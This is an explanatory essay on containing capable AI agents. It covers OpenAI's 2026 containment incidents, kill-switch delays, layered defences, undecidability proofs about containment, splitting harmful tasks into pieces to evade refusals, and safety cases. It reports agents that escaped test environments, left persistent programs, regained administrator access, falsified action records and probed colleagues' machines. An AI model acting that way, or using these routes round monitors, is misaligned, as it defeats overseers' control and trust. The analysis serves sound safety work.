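A developer can return to an earlier version of the weights, or withdraw a model until it has better safeguards, but neither step undoes what the model has already done. OpenAI quickly closed a GitHub submission that its agent had made against instructions, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The result was useful and nobody was harmed, but a leaked customer list would have been just as impossible to recall.

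Rolling back also requires knowing where every copy is. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that everything using the model family behind most of the attack was shut down. Six days later, they found another version still running. If a developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies.

A model running on the developer's own servers is easier to stop than a virus that has spread to strangers' computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central stop system that the company built in the autumn, which tracks every research job that uses a model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor sends the system the number of a job that should stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

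The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers briefly cache permission decisions, a shortcut Saltzer and Schroeder warned against in 1975. An agent working at machine speed can do a lot in that time. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay further.

Responders have to clean up the environment as well as end the run, because cutting off the model doesn't stop programs that an agent has already started or remove what it has left behind. Wijk and colleagues found that in July some agents set up programs to keep sending information to the message board after the agents had finished. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service.

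Someone also has to decide to stop the run, or a rule has to require it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

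## Whether containment can be enough by itself

OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July 2026, and another agent got online from a training environment in September. Some people read these incidents as signs that containment will always fail against a capable enough model, however carefully engineers build it. The argument has three premises:

1. A capable enough agent will find a flaw in any large system that restrains it.
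2. A useful agent needs a large system around it.
3. One flaw is enough.

If all three are true, no company can rely on containment alone for an agent that is both capable and useful.

### Small kernels and offline training

Large systems have flaws, and current models can find them. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own containment, they found flaws in it. But no agent, however skilled, can find a flaw that doesn't exist, so a defender could try to build something small enough to get completely right.

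The best-known attempt is seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of C. In 2009 its developers finished a computer-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires. A program running on seL4 can't escape through a bug that the proof rules out, no matter how capable the program is. The work took about 20 person-years, though models that can write such proofs should greatly reduce the effort needed for the next one.

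The proof assumes that the hardware works as documented. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory, and no proof about a kernel's code could have ruled that out. seL4 also does little beyond keeping programs apart and controlling which of them can communicate, and it leaves files and networking to other software. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service that could connect to it. If that service had been running on seL4, the kernel would still have passed the agents' requests along.

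So a verified kernel is a counterexample to the claim about flaws, but only for the kernel itself. How much other software an agent needs depends on its job. The invoice agent only needs to look up orders and pay suppliers. The bank runs a lot of software, but the agent can reach it only through a payment monitor that a few people could read line by line. A coding agent needs compilers, test programs and packages written by thousands of strangers, and any of these may contain a flaw.

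An agent may also need less access than engineers assumed. OpenAI's switch to a stored copy of the web for training removed a huge number of places where an escaped agent could do harm. But the virtual machines, storage and networks that hold the offline environment are still a large system.

### Three layers

One flaw is enough to defeat a single barrier. Suppose instead that the invoice company has three: the payment monitor, a network filter, and an alarm that stops the agent when it does something unusual. Each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

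1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

If one cause defeats all three layers, they fail together once in 100 attempts, and the second and third add no protection.

A cause that makes several layers fail together is easy to overlook. All three layers might read their lists of permitted suppliers and hosts from one file, so anyone who could change that file could get past all three. Two layers might also be copies of the same model and have the same weaknesses.

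Reliability engineers estimate the cases in between by assuming that a fraction *c* of each layer's failures comes from a shared cause. If each layer fails with probability *p*, all three fail together with a probability of about *cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)³. With *p* at 1 in 100, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | All three layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
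| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even if only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the layers fail together about 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce how often they all fail together. The company would do better to find the shared file and split it up.

The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent, which is reasonable for a model that occasionally does something odd. But once an agent has found a software flaw, it can usually exploit that flaw every time, so it can get past the outer layer and keep trying the next one. Layers mainly delay such an agent, and the delay is useful only if somebody notices the first breach and stops the run.

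TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that both the network filtering and the kill switch failed in the September incident. A kill switch that fails once in 100 times would very probably have worked. One incident can't establish a failure rate, but this one suggests either that the switch was much less reliable than that or that something had weakened both layers.

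If containment has several layers that fail for different reasons, one flaw is not enough to defeat it. It is hard to show in advance that the layers have no shared cause of failure. Engineers would probably have removed any they knew about, so any that remains is likely one they haven't noticed.

### The computability argument

A different argument holds that perfect containment is impossible even with flawless engineering. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) derives this from the theory of computation. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best human minds.

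The argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, somebody could write a program that runs the decider on the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "it stops" and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the decider can't exist.

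Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could examine any program and its input, and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with an input *I*, and run it in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a second program, HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something that certainly harms people.
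4. HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* stops.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether *T* stops.
6. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would do what Turing proved impossible. Harm therefore can't exist.

A perfect container would have to allow a run exactly when the run was harmless, so it would need Harm, a procedure that decides whether a run is harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world.

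The proof is sound, but it concerns a container that judges every possible program and never errs in either direction. It doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable. Alfonseca and colleagues' comparison with busy beavers illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 online volunteers settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

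The Harm procedure also has to predict what a program will do, whereas the payment monitor refuses a $2,000 payment when the agent requests it. The monitor checks only the amount, so it doesn't matter which program the agent ran to reach that request or whether the program would ever have stopped.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) argues that the obstacle already exists in today's agents, because a harness connects a model to a computer that can run any program the model writes. The paper defines a program as dangerous if it behaves identically to some dangerous program, known or unknown. Infinitely many programs can produce the same behaviour, and no filter can recognise all of them. This limits lists of banned programs, but it matters much less for a monitor that checks effects, as long as the harm shows up in an action that the monitor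 controls. If the agent writes harmful code that somebody else later runs on another machine, the monitor never detects the harm.

### Refusing whatever the gatekeeper can't verify

A defender can refuse any program that nobody has shown to be safe, without having to classify every program. This blocks some harmless programs, but a company can accept that, and undecidability proofs don't rule it out. The Linux kernel already does this with eBPF, which lets small programs run inside the kernel. The eBPF verifier admits a program only if it can prove the program safe.

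Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, set out exactly when this works. Let *P* be the set of programs that the rules permit, *O* the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to let through, and *A* the programs it actually admits. The gatekeeper does its job if

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

which means that it admits everything it must and nothing forbidden. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some set *A* between the two has a membership test that always finishes. If *O* contains only short programs of one recognisable form, such a set is easy to find. If *O* contains every safe program, there is none.

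The gatekeeper will always refuse some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. The program searches for a certificate from the gatekeeper that it is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one and must refuse it. The program is still safe, because it searches forever and never performs the forbidden action.

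Refusing that program loses nothing of value, but refusal can also exclude useful programs. A simple rule is to refuse any program in which the forbidden action appears anywhere, even in a part that would never run. In exhaustive tests on tiny model systems, this rule accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. The corresponding rule for keeping a secret, which refuses anything that publishes output, fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Systems this small can be classified exactly, so a better rule could have accepted all the safe ones. The crude rules wrongly refused a share of safe systems that grew quickly with system size.

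Ordinary programs seldom cause the problem the theorem describes. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one among those whose status the tests could settle. The difficult cases are programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, and an argument about untrusted models has to allow for them.

A time limit makes the question answerable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for the full time and watch. But Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that always gives the right answer must sometimes take about as long as the program itself. A company that wants certainty may as well run the program in a sandbox and block the forbidden action if the program attempts it. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for whole agents. With limits on memory and time, it is possible to determine whether an agent is safe,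 but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast as they grow.

The invoice company loses little by refusing requests, because a payment request has only a supplier number and an amount, and the monitor can check both. A software company that ran only code with a proof of safety would have to refuse nearly all the code that people and models write. Alfonseca and colleagues made this point about superintelligence. They note that engineers can verify programs for restricted uses such as train scheduling, but think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people would want it to work on, such as epidemics and climate change.

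In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) defined containment as preventing an artificial general intelligence (AGI) from tampering with its environment without authorisation, while keeping observations of it accurate during tests. An AGI is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They thought existing proposals were too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt, and argued that lighter measures could still reduce the risk. They wanted developers to build these measures early, so that nobody would have to get them perfect on the first try.

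That advice has held up better than their view that a worrying system could be many decades away. The second half of their definition also turned out to matter, because in July 2026 agents at OpenAI tried to falsify records of their actions. OpenAI cut off live internet access only after its agents had got out. The heavier measures also add a lot of work, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the August changes as adding "a substantial safety overhead" to training.

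### Whether training could replace containment

The opposite argument is that a well-trained model needs little containment. A limit matters only when the model tries to exceed it. If training made such attempts rare enough, a company could drop most of its outside controls, along with the delays and blocked tasks they cause. Training can also help with rules that no monitor can fully enforce. For example, a well-trained model may notice that an invoice looks wrong, even though a monitor can't check whether it is genuine.

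*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, but gives two reasons not to make them the only boundary.

Instructions can be ambiguous. Suppose a manager types "Settle the Harlow account before the audit". This could mean paying the balance or working out which of the disputed charges are correct. A model with good intentions could choose the wrong meaning and pay $5,000 that the company doesn't owe. A written policy might also misstate what the manager wants, as the paper acknowledges, but a $200 limit would stop the payment even if the model misread the instruction.

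Instructions also don't cover situations nobody expected. When OpenAI replayed its long-running model's earlier tasks in July 2026, the model found that a resource it had been using was missing. It began exploring other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI found no good reason for this but rated the behaviour low in severity.

The paper's other reason is that a model's behaviour can vary between runs. If the invoice agent fails in one task out of 10,000 and handles 1,000 tasks a day, it will fail about once every ten days. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that, the company would need about 30,000 test runs without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the real work. Developers can remove the randomness so that a model always gives the same output for the same input. This makes a failure easier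 to reproduce, but a slightly different invoice may still lead to a different decision.

Training a model to refuse harmful tasks also works less well when the model sees only part of a task. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment in which models refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of harmful tasks presented whole. When the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking pieces and ran each piece in a separate session, the refusal rate fell to between 5.5% and 16.6%. Better values would not have helped much, because no single session gave the model enough information to recognise the harm.

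Training alone may well be enough where mistakes do little harm and somebody will catch them, as when an agent drafts letters that a clerk reads before sending. It is a poor basis for letting an agent move money, because the company would have to trust an error rate that it can't measure well.

### Guarantees outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the guarantees should come from outside the model, but it doesn't claim that containment is sufficient. It proposes that models do the reasoning and planning while independent mechanisms authorise the actions. It leaves deception by models and the larger question of existential risk out of scope.

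They give three reasons for preferring explicit rules to trained behaviour. People can see which rule blocked an action. Engineers can check the rules and their enforcement against a specification. And if the enforcement works and the meaning of the rules stays fixed, tightening a rule never permits an action it used to forbid. For example, if the company lowers its payment limit from $200 to $150, a payment of $201 stays blocked. Retraining a model to be more careful about payments doesn't guarantee that it will still refuse everything else it used to refuse.

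The paper replies to the argument from capability that the July incident violated known principles, so it doesn't show that containment is inherently ineffective. That is a fair reply about July, but it doesn't show that engineers will find the next indirect route before a model does. The paper concedes that this is hard when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. The disagreement is therefore largely about how small a system can be and still support a useful agent, and the answer will differ between handling invoices and doing open-ended research.

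### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI combines training, containment and monitoring, and changes the balance between them as a model moves toward release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out three stages, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports what happens in each.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|---|
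| Research | No live internet | Isolation, monitoring of all activity, an automatic pause if the model gets online |
| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Tests of the model's behaviour and of whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect | Further safety tests, alerts from internal use, testing by outside parties |

OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Containment is tightest in the research stage, when, OpenAI notes, a model may not have finished its safety training. Once employees can use the model, it can access the internet and the company's own systems, and OpenAI relies much more on training and monitoring. Training and containment thus partly substitute for each other, and a mistake in the review could give a badly trained model broad access.

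According to EconoTimes, the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and OpenAI did not claim that its new environments were impossible to breach. The company has also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not yet meet its safety standards.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring: probes of the model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a broader automated investigation. People then respond to the findings. Miss rates can't be multiplied, as they can for independent barriers, when layers examine only what an earlier layer has flagged. If three such layers each miss one bad action in 100, the system misses about three in 100, because all three must flag a bad action for the system to catch it. The extra layers are useful mainly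 for weeding out false alarms. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic, which could reveal what the probes missed.

OpenAI sells a product built on the same combination. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots, which are agents that run continuously for a customer. Each dot has its own protected computer and a model trained to understand what the customer means. A separate check runs before the dot acts, and the customer can add rules.

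### Safety cases

A company that combines several defences needs a way to decide whether they are enough together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries were the first to use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

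One claim in the case for the invoice agent might be that it can't lose more than $500 a day. The evidence would be a limit that the bank enforces, and the argument would assume that the agent has no second credential. A reviewer could then look for one. A claim that the agent pays only genuine invoices would rest partly on tests of the model and would be much weaker. Writing the two claims separately keeps the strong evidence for the first from lending credibility to the second.

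In September 2026 OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigating incidents in which a model misbehaved.

Anthropic's published policy has used a similar idea. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The requirement doesn't specify how much of the reduction should come from containment. Anthropic's Claude Code combines permission rules, a model that judges actions and an optional sandbox.

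Critics doubt that any such combination is reliable yet. Franco and Gershenson conclude that guardrails, lists of permitted tools and certificates can give only imperfect safety. EconoTimes reported on 18 November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs there were and how far each agent got, but the problem appears to have gone well beyond the two incidents that became famous. The state is asking for a court order requiring safeguards, so its complaint is evidently that OpenAI contained its models badly, not that nobody could contain them.
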